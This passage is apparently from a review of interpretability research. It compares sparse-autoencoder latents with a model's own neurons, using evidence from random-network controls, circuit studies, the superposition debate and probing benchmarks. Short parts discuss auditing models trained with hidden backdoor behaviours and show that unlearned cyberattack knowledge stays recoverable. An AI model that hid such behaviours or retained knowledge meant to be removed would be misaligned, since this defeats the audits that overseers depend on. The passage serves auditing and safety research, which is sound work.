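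"Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders" reports that only 7% of the latents were dead in its largest autoencoder for GPT-4. It also reports many latents with easily recognisable patterns. But when it looked at randomly chosen activations, rather than only the strongest, it found that a large fraction did not yet fit a single concept well enough, especially in GPT-4.

### Networks with random weights

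A high rating is hard to interpret without knowing how latents from a network that had learned nothing would score. Bricken and colleagues tested this by shuffling the weights of their one-layer network and training a new dictionary on it. The human rater preferred the latents from the trained network, but the median automated score was higher for those from the shuffled network.

The shuffled network had more latents that fired on only one token, such as "file" or a full stop, which made them trivial to describe and predict. Among the remaining latents, those from the trained network scored higher, while those from the shuffled network scored about as badly as polysemantic neurons. The test of output effects also separated the two networks, since latents from the shuffled one scored 50%, the same as guessing.

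Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, extended the comparison to larger networks. They used the Pythia family of language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained TopK autoencoders on five versions of each:

- the normal trained model;
- a model in which random numbers, with the same mean and variance as the originals, replaced all the weights;
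- the same, but keeping the trained *embeddings*, the lists of numbers with which the model first represents each token;
- the model as it was before training began;
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of the embedding each time a token appears, so that the same word never looks the same twice.

Llama 3.1 70B described 100 latents sampled from each autoencoder. It was then given passages with some tokens marked, and judged whether the marks correctly showed where the latent fired.

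In the largest model, the scores for the trained network and the random networks overlapped, and only the version with fresh noise scored near chance. The gap between trained and random networks was larger in the smaller models. Explained variance and other common measures were also often similar for trained and random networks. Heap and colleagues write that automated scores distinguished trained from random networks in the earlier one-layer study. That is true of the latents that responded to more than one token, but not of the overall median.

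They offer two explanations. The first is that the sparse structure is already in the text, where any given word is absent most of the time, and a random network simply passes it on. Suppose the input is $x=Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are feature directions and $z$ is a sparse list of strengths. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx=(WD)\,z.$$

A linear step changes the directions of the features but leaves the sparse list of their strengths unchanged. An autoencoder could therefore recover features of the text from a network that has done nothing useful with them. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, but in a small example the sparse structure remained after these too.

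The second explanation is that random networks create or strengthen sparse structure themselves. Heap and colleagues passed two artificial datasets, one made of sparse features and the other of Gaussian noise, through an untrained two-layer network. Before this step, autoencoders could encode the sparse features much more sparsely than the noise at the same reconstruction quality. Afterwards, the difference was much smaller. Word vectors also became easier to encode sparsely after passing through such a network. The researchers found some support for both explanations and did not determine which matters more.

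If the first explanation is right, a latent for "file" in a random network reflects something real about the text and its description is correct, but it would be wrong to conclude that the network had learned the concept. If the second is right, some of the structure comes from the network's design and would appear regardless of the input.

Heap and colleagues found a difference between trained and random networks that the average scores had hidden. They measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained networks, this spread increased in later layers, as expected if the latents there respond to more abstract properties. In random networks it stayed low, so most latents fired on one or a few tokens. The spread alone cannot identify abstract latents, because it was also high in the version with fresh noise, where descriptions were useless. The evidence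 that a latent is abstract is stronger if it both fires on many different tokens and has an accurate description.

Tests against known concepts distinguished trained from random networks much more clearly than interpretability ratings did, in both board games and protein models. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is different because its meaningful concepts are often rare, while useful ideas in chess need not be. The type of test probably matters too, since any pattern that someone can describe can earn a good interpretability rating, whether or not it matches a known concept. Heap and colleagues tested one family of models and used one model to write the descriptions, and they don't claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones.

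### Autoencoders with random parts

Randomising the network tests whether its training matters. Korznikov and colleagues, whose artificial data showed good reconstruction without recovery of the true features, also tested whether the autoencoder's own training matters. They used activations from real language models and restricted the autoencoder in three ways:

- a **frozen decoder**, whose directions stay at random values while the encoder trains normally;
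- a **soft-frozen decoder**, whose directions can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting points;
- a **frozen encoder**, whose templates stay random, so that training can adjust only the firing thresholds and the decoder.

The idea for the soft-frozen decoder came from an observation in normal training. After 5% of the training steps, one autoencoder already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, yet most of its decoder directions had barely moved.

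They compared these versions with a fully trained autoencoder on reconstruction, automated interpretability and two other tests. *Sparse probing* selects the one or five latents that best separate examples of a concept from other text, then measures how accurately a simple classifier can detect the concept from them. The concepts included professions, languages and news topics.

The other test, RAVEL, measures whether replacing latents can change one fact without changing others. The model processes a statement about Paris, and the researchers replace some of the latents on the word "Paris" with their values for "Tokyo". A learned mask selects which latents to replace. If the aim is to change the country, the model should place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French. The score is the average of how often the intended fact changes and how often the others stay the same.

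The following results are for BatchTopK autoencoders with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160, trained on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B.

| | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

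The soft-frozen decoder scored 0.88 on automated interpretability, and the fully trained autoencoder scored 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good results on these tests are not enough to show that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features.

The results support this conclusion, but less strongly than the paper's summary suggests. According to the summary, the restricted versions match full training on all four measures, but that comparison uses the best version for each measure, and no single version does that well on all four. The frozen decoder did best on probing but explained far less variance than the fully trained autoencoder (0.57 against 0.85, and 0.58 against 0.85 with a JumpReLU design). The soft-frozen decoder did best on RAVEL but fell well behind when the probe could use five latents. Across two models, three layers and two designs, with three runs each, full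 training was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on one-latent probing and in 20 of 30 on RAVEL.

The RAVEL scores are also easy to misread, because an edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5. It would fail to change the intended fact but would preserve all the others. Compared with that baseline, the frozen decoder's 0.55 is a small effect and the fully trained autoencoder's 0.72 is a much larger one. In a later layer of Gemma and in Llama 3 8B, every version scored between 0.48 and 0.53, including the fully trained ones. This suggests that the edits hardly worked in any version, so these scores provide little evidence about whether training matters.

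The soft-frozen decoder came close to full training on ratings and on RAVEL, but Korznikov and colleagues argue that it cannot have found the right directions. Activations in Gemma 2 2B have 2,304 dimensions, so the chance that any of the 73,728 random starting points has a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with a given feature is less than 1 in $10^{315}$. The researchers infer that the good scores come from efficient use of nearly random directions.

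This calculation shows that a soft-frozen direction cannot match a given feature exactly, but it can still come a long way towards it. Let $d_0$ be the starting direction and $f$ a feature at right angles to it. The direction

$$d=0.8\,d_0+0.6\,f$$

has length one, because $0.64+0.36=1$. Its cosine similarity to the starting point is 0.8, so it is allowed, and its similarity to the feature is 0.6. Since random directions in 2,304 dimensions are nearly at right angles to any given feature, almost any latent could move this far towards almost any feature. Without training, the most similar of 73,728 random directions would typically have a similarity of only about 0.1. A soft-frozen decoder can therefore learn a great deal, and its good results do not show that learning is unnecessary.

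Stricter limits weaken this objection. When each direction had to keep a similarity of 0.95 to its starting direction, it could reach a similarity of only about 0.31 to a feature at right angles to where it started. Explained variance fell to 0.69, but scores were still 0.68 on RAVEL and 0.64 on one-latent probing. These two scores therefore depend fairly little on how well the decoder's directions match anything in the network.

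The two versions with a restricted decoder could still get high interpretability ratings because their encoders were fully trainable. A description only has to predict when a latent fires, which depends on the encoder. These ratings show that an encoder can learn describable firing patterns even when its latents have poor output directions. The version with a frozen encoder is a better control for ratings, and it did much worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7. Those latents are still a reason for caution about the ratings, because their templates were random. One, for example, responded to words for kindness and other good qualities in people.

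Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a critique of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not a rejection of the method. They recommend that anyone who proposes a new design also train the three restricted versions and report the gap on each measure separately. Beating all three by a wide margin would be better evidence that a design had learned real features than a high score alone.

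### Latents that match a label by chance

The frozen versions may have done well on probing partly because a large dictionary has so many latents that some match a concept by chance. If none of 32,768 latents were linked to positive film reviews, about 1,600 would still pass a test for that link with a 5% false positive rate.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied a statistical method for limiting such false discoveries. It gives every latent a *knockoff*, an artificial variable that has the same correlations with the other latents but no connection of its own to the labels. A classifier then learns to predict the labels from the latents and the knockoffs together. If $\beta_j$ is the weight it gives to latent $j$ and $\tilde\beta_j$ the weight it gives to the knockoff, the latent's score is

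$$W_j=|\beta_j|-|\tilde\beta_j|.$$

A latent with no real connection to the labels is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it, so its score is equally likely to be negative or positive. The number of latents with scores below $-t$ therefore gives an estimate of how many of those above $t$ got there by luck. The method picks the smallest threshold $t$ for which

$$\frac{1+\#\{j: W_j\le -t\}}{\#\{j: W_j\ge t\}}\le q,$$

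where $q$ is the share of false discoveries that the researcher is willing to accept on average.

Enkhbayar used 4,096 sentences from film reviews, labelled as positive or negative, and a public dictionary for Pythia 70M. The method needs more examples than latents, so he kept only the 512 latents with the highest average activation. With $q$ set to 10%, 129 of them passed. This means that at most 11 latents scored lower than their knockoffs by at least the threshold.

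The 10% limit holds exactly only if the knockoffs imitate the latents correctly. Enkhbayar generated them as if the latents followed a bell curve, but a sparse latent is zero on most inputs. For example, two of the ten highest-scoring latents fired on only about 5% to 7% of inputs. The true share of false discoveries could therefore exceed 10%.

The paper also concludes that the other 75% of the latents are noise or spurious correlations, which doesn't follow. A latent for dates or French text might be meaningful but unrelated to whether a reviewer liked a film. Other latents may be related too weakly to detect in this sample, or may carry information that overlaps with another latent's. Passing the test also doesn't show that the network uses a latent.

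## Learned features compared with the network's own neurons

A language model's neurons are also features learned without concept labels, since training adjusts them to predict the next token. The network already computes with them, so using them as features requires no second round of training and leaves no reconstruction error. A learned dictionary is therefore worth having only if its features improve on the neurons.

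In 2023 it seemed obvious that learned features would be easier to interpret than neurons. The median neuron in Bricken and colleagues' ratings scored 0 out of 14. A project that Nick Cammarata started at OpenAI used a language model to explain the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL and succeeded for only 1.7% of them. Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, has since re-examined the model with newer tools. He estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. GPT-2 XL has not changed, so the increase comes from better tools and a different standard for what counts as an explanation.

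### The two poles of a neuron

The neurons in these studies belong to the *MLP layers*, which process each token's activation separately. Each neuron computes one number, and the layer adds that number times a fixed *output vector* to the residual stream. In most current models the number is

$$a=\mathrm{SiLU}(g\cdot x)\,(u\cdot x),\qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(t)=\frac{t}{1+e^{-t}},$$

where $x$ is the incoming activation and $g$ and $u$ are two lists of weights. The first factor acts as a gate. If $g\cdot x$ is 4, the gate is open and the factor is about 3.9, so the neuron's value is about 11.8 when $u\cdot x$ is 3 and about −11.8 when it is −3. If $g\cdot x$ is −4, the factor is about −0.07 and the neuron barely fires either way.

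A neuron of this kind can therefore have large positive or large negative values, and these two extremes are its *poles*. The layer adds the neuron's output vector at the positive pole and subtracts it at the negative pole. Quite different inputs can produce the two poles, so researchers often describe each one separately.

### Circuits made of neurons

One way to compare neurons with latents is to count how many of each it takes to account for a particular behaviour. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, did this for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. The model has to continue "The parents" with "are" and "The parent" with "is", including in sentences where another noun comes in between. The researchers estimated how much each unit contributed to the preference for the correct verb and kept the units with the highest estimates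 as the *circuit*. They then set all the others to their average values. If $m$ is the average preference for the correct verb, the circuit's *faithfulness* is

$$\frac{m(\text{circuit only})-m(\text{all units averaged})}{m(\text{full model})-m(\text{all units averaged})}.$$

A value of 1 means the circuit alone does as well as the whole model. They also averaged out the circuit and left everything else in place, which should bring the ratio close to 0.

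About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests. The count treats the same neuron at two token positions as two units. Circuits made of latents from public autoencoders needed about as many units. Earlier comparisons had favoured autoencoders partly because they represented neurons by the MLP layer's output instead of the neurons' own values. That output is the sum of all the neurons' output vectors and, like the residual stream, has no preferred axes. Switching to the neurons' own values made the neuron circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better method of estimating contributions closed the remaining gap with autoencoders.

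Subject-verb agreement is a simple task, and even a small circuit may be hard to interpret, so Arora and colleagues also asked a chat version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 neurons with large contributions and selected by hand 23 that had meaningful automated descriptions. These fell into six groups, including ones for Texas, for capitals and for saying "Austin". Other researchers had found similar groups in a different model using learned features. Scaling a group's activations up or down changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing the Texas group, for example, made the model name the capital of another state. Across 50 such questions, scaling a single neuron could usually change the answer from the capital to the state.

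Choosing 23 of the 257 neurons leaves most of the circuit unexplained, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that there are still too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. The circuit may also not be unique. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) cites work that found structurally different circuits for one task, all sparse and faithful. It also reports that two standard ways of removing a neuron gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons. One sets the neuron to zero, and the other replaces its value with one from another input. Working with neurons avoids the arbitrary choices in training a dictionary, but the choice of intervention still affects which neurons seem to matter.

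A network's design can make its circuits much easier to read. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a language model built to have sparse neurons. In one children's story about a hungry character, 11 neurons were enough to reach a faithfulness of 0.95 for the prediction "eat". For 14 of 15 further examples, 50 or fewer were enough, with a median of 12.

### Cats, cars and the debate over superposition

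Superposition is the usual explanation for polysemantic neurons. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) argues that this explanation is mostly wrong, although Cammarata helped establish the evidence for it.

The best-known evidence is the neuron in Inception v1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now describes it as a detector of V shapes. It also fires on fox faces, V-shaped flames and pool tables, but not on a Doberman's face or a snail's shell. The new description therefore covers much more than cats and cars, and it can also be used to predict which images won't activate the neuron. Head Topics reported in *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* that a later revision to the essay says the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape.

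Cammarata calls the general pattern *recursive generalization*. As a neuron develops during training, it acquires offshoots, which then acquire their own. One neuron in a language model detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Another fired mostly on "pr" but also on some encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. In *I Can See Everything*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Cammarata's explanation that the decoded addresses also contained "pr" words.

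His strongest evidence against superposition comes from retraining image models. Almost none of the neurons in Inception v1's last layer were easy to interpret. After he improved the architecture without changing the model's size or training data, 99% to 100% were. If a shortage of neurons had caused the mixing, it should have remained. He also trained versions of the improved model across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories, such as all cars instead of particular kinds, but did not combine unrelated categories. But the toy experiments by Elhage and colleagues show that superposition can arise, and it may be less useful in a classifier for a fixed set of images than in a language model that has to store a vast number of rare facts.

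If Cammarata is right that neurons are readable, that is evidence against superposition in the MLP layers, but superposition could still be common in the residual stream. The residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B has only 4,096 dimensions, and each of the model's 459,000 neurons adds its own output vector to it. If most neurons represent one feature each, and those features are mostly different, the residual stream must carry far more features than it has dimensions.

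*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes another way that neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, besides the one Bricken and colleagues described. Features can be at right angles to one another and still not line up with neurons. For example, two neurons could represent "cat" as $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and "car" as $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$. The features don't overlap, and there are no more features than neurons, but the first neuron fires for both.

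For the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Each neuron's two poles are counted separately, so a neuron with a different job at each pole does not add to the share that look mixed. The 90% figure also depends on how weak an activation is included. At weaker activations, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata calls the audit preliminary and treats the percentage as a rough guide.

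Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the definition of a single meaning is too loose and that several of the examples still look polysemantic. He called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability" (IBTimes UK, *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*). How much his objection matters depends on the purpose. The link from "iy" to "do it yourself" makes sense once traced, and it counts against the idea that networks combine concepts arbitrarily. But nobody would have predicted the link knowing only that the neuron detects "iy", so someone monitoring the neuron could still misread its activation.

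### Predicting neurons from their descriptions

A description is harder to criticize as loose if it makes predictions. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested such descriptions on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each token through only a few of its many groups of neurons. Cammarata is also one of the paper's five authors.

Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in each run of the model raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence comes from values above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd, so the descriptions focus on those values.

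They then traced what made each neuron fire and how later parts of the network used its output, and grouped the cases by function. Two passages with nothing obvious in common can belong to the same group if the neuron does the same thing in both. Most neurons had a single group, or one that mattered far more than the rest. Exceptions included a neuron for Colorado that occasionally has a separate function related to tornadoes. Because random networks can also yield describable latents, this kind of analysis needs a control. Tigges and colleagues used random directions as baselines, which would show whether the neurons' own axes are special or whether any direction would give similar results.

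AI agents wrote the descriptions, and the researchers tested them in several ways. In one test, a language model used a neuron's description to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy. This test is easy because descriptions that are too broad can also pass it, whether they describe neurons or latents.

In a second, harder test, the researchers removed a neuron, which makes the model's predictions worse. They then tried to reverse the damage by putting back values that a language model had simulated from the description alone. For strong activations, this reversed 73% of the damage that could be reversed. The score measures how much the simulated values improve the network's own predictions, so a description that was too broad would lower it by producing values in the wrong places. The agents could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than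 anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens. This shows that the descriptions capture something that drives the neurons, though other inputs might drive them too.

### What weak activations could hide

All of these results mainly concern strong activations, and researchers have worried for years that neurons look most interpretable when they activate strongly. Anthropic had earlier tried to make neurons more readable with a new activation function, called SoLU, which penalised superposition but made the model worse. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* recounts that adding a normalisation step restored the performance, and that the researchers came to suspect it did so partly by letting superposition back in through smaller activations.

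For example, suppose a feature's direction is spread evenly over 400 neurons, with a weight of 0.05 on each. When the feature is present with strength 4, it raises each neuron's activation by only 0.2. If each neuron also has a main concept that drives its activation to 10, the passages that activate it most strongly will all be about that concept, and the neuron's description will be accurate. But a later layer can still detect the feature at full strength by taking the weighted sum over the 400 neurons, which is 400 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 4. If one of the 400 main concepts is also present, it changes the sum by only 0.5.

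The small effect of removing weak activations suggests that language models don't depend much on features like this for ordinary text. They could still depend on rare ones, which affect average loss as little as they affect reconstruction error. If removing a feature raises the loss by 5 on one token in a million, the average rises by only 0.000005, which is too little to notice in a 2.9% change.

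Nanda also points out that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. Hindustan Times gives the fanciful example of a neuron for pointed objects that, together with one for socks, forms part of a plan to take over the world. A list of what individual neurons respond to doesn't show which combinations the network will use. The choice of text matters too, because a description that holds on a sample of ordinary text may fail in situations that nobody has tested. Anticipating behaviour in those situations is one purpose of interpretability, as the blogger testingthewaters (2026) notes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*.

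### One neuron's output and many neurons' facts

Most studies of polysemantic neurons look at the inputs that make them fire. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looks instead at what the neurons add to the residual stream. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, one neuron fires on prompts about two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron makes the model more likely to produce "John". An automated description of the inputs that activate this neuron did not mention the name.

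A neuron's output vector is fixed, so if it contained two unrelated concepts, both would enter the residual stream whenever the neuron fired strongly. Shone and Dunlap translated output vectors into words and found unrelated concepts together in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. But the translation into words could miss a component too faint to affect it, so it is better evidence of a neuron's main effect than of everything the neuron does.

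A harder problem for interpreting single neurons is that facts are spread over many of them. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, though those neurons mostly represented concepts related to the fact. This is more like the Dallas circuit, in which separate groups handled Texas, capitals and Austin, than the 400 neurons in the arithmetic above, whose individual descriptions would give no hint of the feature they share. It suggests that a researcher could piece together how a model recalls a fact, but would be wrong to expect a single neuron to contain it.

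### Direct comparisons

Some studies still find that learned features do better. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) compared the latents of sparse autoencoders with the own units of Gemma 2 2B and DeepSeek-R1, using five datasets labelled with concepts. They measured how much the distribution of each unit's activations differed between concepts. If a unit has the same range of values for sports and for politics, its value can't be used to tell which is present. The latents separated the concepts better than the models' own units did. They also allowed more precise control over a concept when the researchers partly suppressed units instead of switching them off.

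This is good evidence that latents are more selective, but it doesn't contradict the results on circuits. A unit can separate labelled concepts well even if the network doesn't rely on it, and a neuron, like the one for "John", can serve the same function in the network on inputs with different labels. The result of such a comparison also depends on which of the model's units it includes, given that Arora and colleagues found a hundredfold difference between two ways of measuring the same layer.

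Principal components, like autoencoders, are an alternative to neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that they gave more complete and more understandable explanations than neurons did in AlexNet, an early image classifier. AlexNet dates from 2012, so this result may not apply to newer designs if Cammarata is right that architecture made early networks hard to interpret.

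*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) used even less information, recording only whether each neuron's value was positive or negative for a given word. In several language models, patterns of signs identified at least 165 of 175 concepts better than a chance baseline. But the axes of the residual stream did almost as well, although there is no architectural reason for them to be meaningful. Information about a concept can evidently be present in almost any set of axes, so finding it in the neurons does not show that neurons are the right units.

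Learned features and neurons also differ in stability. In some dictionaries, most latents changed with the random seed. A network's neurons are fixed unless the network is retrained, when they might change too. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) looked for neurons in independently trained models that were each other's closest match in activity on the same inputs. It found such pairs in both language and vision models, and the examples it shows fire on the same recognisable concepts. At least some neurons therefore reflect something common to different training runs.

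### Using neurons for detection, steering and audits

If neurons are readable enough, a researcher should be able to choose useful ones without training anything. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) had an AI agent or a simple similarity search pick neurons based on their descriptions, the passages that activated them most, and the words their output vectors promoted. They used the chosen neurons' activations to detect harmful text and the neurons' output vectors to steer the model.

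The neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered the model's behaviour about as well as trained methods. Neurons are therefore a strong starting point for someone who has no labelled examples, and a dictionary would have to outperform them to be worth training.

Shone and Dunlap also compared neurons before and after additional training. They studied models that other researchers had trained to have hidden behaviours, including backdoors, which only a particular trigger sets off. The additional training mostly reused functions that the neurons already had, so the neurons that changed could help an auditor find the hidden behaviour.

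The same comparison exposed a problem with *unlearning*, which is training intended to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. According to Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026), Shone and Dunlap gave 1,987 multiple-choice questions about knowledge useful for cyberattacks to 23 public models that had undergone unlearning. On the standard test, the models' accuracy had fallen towards chance. But when the researchers compared the probabilities each model assigned to the full text of each answer, 14 of the 23 still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions that the original model had answered correctly.

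After unlearning with the methods that scored best on the standard test, some neurons fired 20 to 100 times more strongly on cybersecurity text than before, while staying weak on other text. The extra activation disrupted the model's answers without erasing the underlying knowledge. In some of these models, restoring a small group of the altered neurons brought back the lost answers, while restoring randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect. This is unusually direct evidence that particular neurons cause a behaviour, but finding them required a copy of the model from before the unlearning.

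## Detecting and steering known concepts, compared with supervised methods

A practical test of a dictionary is whether its latents help researchers detect a known concept in a model's activations, such as harmful requests, or change how strongly the model expresses it. Supervised methods can do both when labelled examples are available, so latents should be compared with them.

If latents were the network's real concepts, classifiers trained on them should have an advantage over classifiers trained on raw activations, especially when labels are scarce. An activation contains thousands of numbers, so a linear classifier given 20 labelled examples can nearly always find a weighting of those numbers that separates the examples perfectly, and many such weightings will fail on new text. If one latent matched the concept exactly, the classifier would only have to pick that latent and set a threshold.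 The latent should also keep working when the style or language of the text changes but the concept does not.

### Detection with few, unbalanced or wrong labels

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. One task is to decide whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Harder tasks include deciding whether a headline ran on the front page and whether one sentence logically follows from another. The researchers mainly used Gemma 2 9B and repeated the core experiments on Llama 3.1 8B.

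For each text, they passed the model's activation at the last token through a public autoencoder. They then used sparse probing, training a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between positive and negative examples. They compared this with five ordinary classifiers trained directly on the activations: logistic regression, logistic regression after principal component analysis, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. They scored each classifier by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

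If researchers train probes on many autoencoders and report the best test score, some probes will win by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues avoided this by picking the method with the best validation score for each task, then recording its score on separate test data. They did this once with only ordinary classifiers to choose from and once with SAE probes added. If SAE probes are useful, adding them should raise the test score.

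With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe scored best on the validation data in 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. The researchers had expected little benefit here, so they made the tasks harder by cutting the training set to as few as two examples and varying the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. SAE probes then scored best on the validation data in up to 40 tasks, but the average test score did not improve at any setting. The researchers also flipped up to half of the training labels. Wrong labels make validation scores unreliable, so for this test they compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and the SAE probe again did no better.

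An earlier Anthropic study found a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset. Its probes used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text, not just its value at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on 60 of their tasks, the share of tasks that SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the SAE probes now used the whole text, while the ordinary classifiers still used only one token. The Anthropic study's baseline also used the whole text, by taking the highest value of each activation coordinate across tokens, but this works poorly because single coordinates of the residual stream need not mean anything. When Kantamneni and colleagues instead trained a classifier that learns which tokens to give weight to, the SAE probes' share of wins dropped to 8.7%.

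Latents also seemed useful for finding faults in the data. One latent for ungrammatical text fired on many sentences that a standard collection labels as grammatical, and most of these did contain errors. A panel of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels in a sample from the collection. Logistic regression turned up the same kind of mistake, however. On the sentences where the panel and the labels disagreed, the latent matched the panel more often than logistic regression did. But the two methods were about equally accurate overall, so the latent must have done worse on the sentences whose labels were right.

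### When the data change

Eight of the tasks had a second test set that differed from the training data, for example by being in another language or by having cartoon characters in place of historical figures. SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression on these sets. In one task, a single latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French, where it didn't fire on the phrase at all. Some latents do work across languages, such as the one for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, but an English description evidently isn't enough to show that a latent will.

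Kantamneni and colleagues also asked a language model to rank the latents in three of these probes by relevance, so they could remove those that seemed to reflect spurious patterns in the training data. This raised the AUC on the changed data in two of the tasks, by 0.02 and 0.05, but reversed little of the drop, and the relevant latents themselves did not carry over to the changed data.

Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, looked at a more abstract concept, whether a question can be answered from the information given. They searched a dictionary of 131,072 latents for Gemma 2 using 2,000 questions about short passages. On similar questions, the best latents were right about 80% of the time and a linear probe about 90%. They then tested both on questions asking for the value of an equation in which a variable might be undefined, and on questions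 asking the age of a person who might not be famous. Results varied widely for latents and probes alike. Both did well on the equations, but the linear probe did badly on the age questions, where a few latents did considerably better.

In an earlier layer, the researchers found good latents for several of the other question types, but the original search had not picked them. Combining latents improved accuracy on the original questions but did not beat the best single latent on the new ones. Part of the problem is therefore choosing latents. Someone without labelled examples of the new type would have had no way to find the right ones.

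Google DeepMind's interpretability team also reached a negative conclusion about SAEs in March 2025, after studying the detection of harmful intent on familiar and new kinds of data. The team announced that it would give SAE research lower priority, a decision that Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, connect with that year's large negative evaluations. According to agarriga, in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, the team turned to probes instead, and many other researchers then lost interest in SAEs, which agarriga considers an overreaction. The team's conclusion is not fully independent of the study with 113 tasks, because DeepMind's Neel Nanda was that study's senior author.

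### Why a probe on latents might fail

A probe on a few latents can fail for several reasons. The autoencoder may have lost the information or spread it over many latents. Or the network may not represent the concept at all, in which case no dictionary could have a latent for it. These results therefore don't by themselves show that latents are not the network's concepts.

Good reconstruction does not rule out spreading. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) gives a short proof for a linear autoencoder whose decoder directions are at right angles. If $W$ is the decoder matrix and $Q$ any rotation, the rotated decoder $W'=WQ$ satisfies

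$$W'W'^\top = WQQ^\top W^\top = WW^\top,$$

so it reconstructs every input exactly as before. A probe that sees all the latents can undo the rotation and loses nothing. A latent that used to track one concept, however, may now track a mixture of several.

A researcher can separate the explanations by training the same kind of classifier on the same labels three times, with different inputs:

| Activation | Reconstruction | A few latents | Likely explanation |
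|---|---|---|---|
| fails | fails | fails | The layer has no linear representation of the concept |
| works | fails | fails | The autoencoder lost the information |
| works | works | fails | The information is spread over many latents |

This needs many labels, because a classifier with thousands of inputs may otherwise fail merely for lack of data. Even if the classifier succeeds on the activation, only an intervention can test whether the network uses the concept.

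There is some evidence that concepts are spread across several latents. In the 113 tasks, probes using 128 latents did better than probes using 16. The evidence is clearer in the board-game models, where groups of latents recovered far more of the board than the best single latents did.

Kantamneni and colleagues also suggest that even a perfect dictionary might give only a mild advantage over ordinary classifiers. If so, a dictionary's loss to logistic regression is weak evidence about whether its latents are real features. They propose checking this on models whose true features are known. If a probe limited to a few of those features also failed to beat logistic regression, the comparison would be a poor test of dictionaries.

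### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), the best-known comparison, covers both detection and steering. It uses 500 concepts for each of four layers in two sizes of Gemma 2, taken from automated descriptions of latents in public dictionaries. This should have favoured the autoencoders, because every concept already had a latent that supposedly stood for it. For each concept, a language model wrote texts that contained it, and the supervised methods learned from 144 examples.

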